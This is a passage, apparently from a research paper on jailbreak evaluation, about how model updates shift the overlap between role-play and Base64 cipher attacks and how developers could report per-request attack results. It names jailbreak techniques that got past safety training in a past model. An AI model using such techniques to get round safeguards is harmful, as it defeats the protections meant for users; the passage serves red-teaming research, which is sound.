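An update could also change the overlap between two attacks if the new safety data cover only one of them. Claude v1.3, for example, resisted role-play but answered some requests in Base64. On a model like that, a role-play attack and a cipher attack would succeed on few of the same requests, even if they had often succeeded on the same ones in an earlier version.

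To be useful here, developers' reports would need to give the result of each attack on each request, because success rates alone only set limits on overlap. Developers could publish these results without revealing the jailbreak prompts or the harmful answers, much as Chang and colleagues released their judge's labels for each prompt without the text. When a deployed model is updated, it would also help to test both prompts saved from the old version and prompts rebuilt for the new one. If the saved prompts fail and the rebuilt ones succeed on the same requests as before, the update has blocked particular wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.
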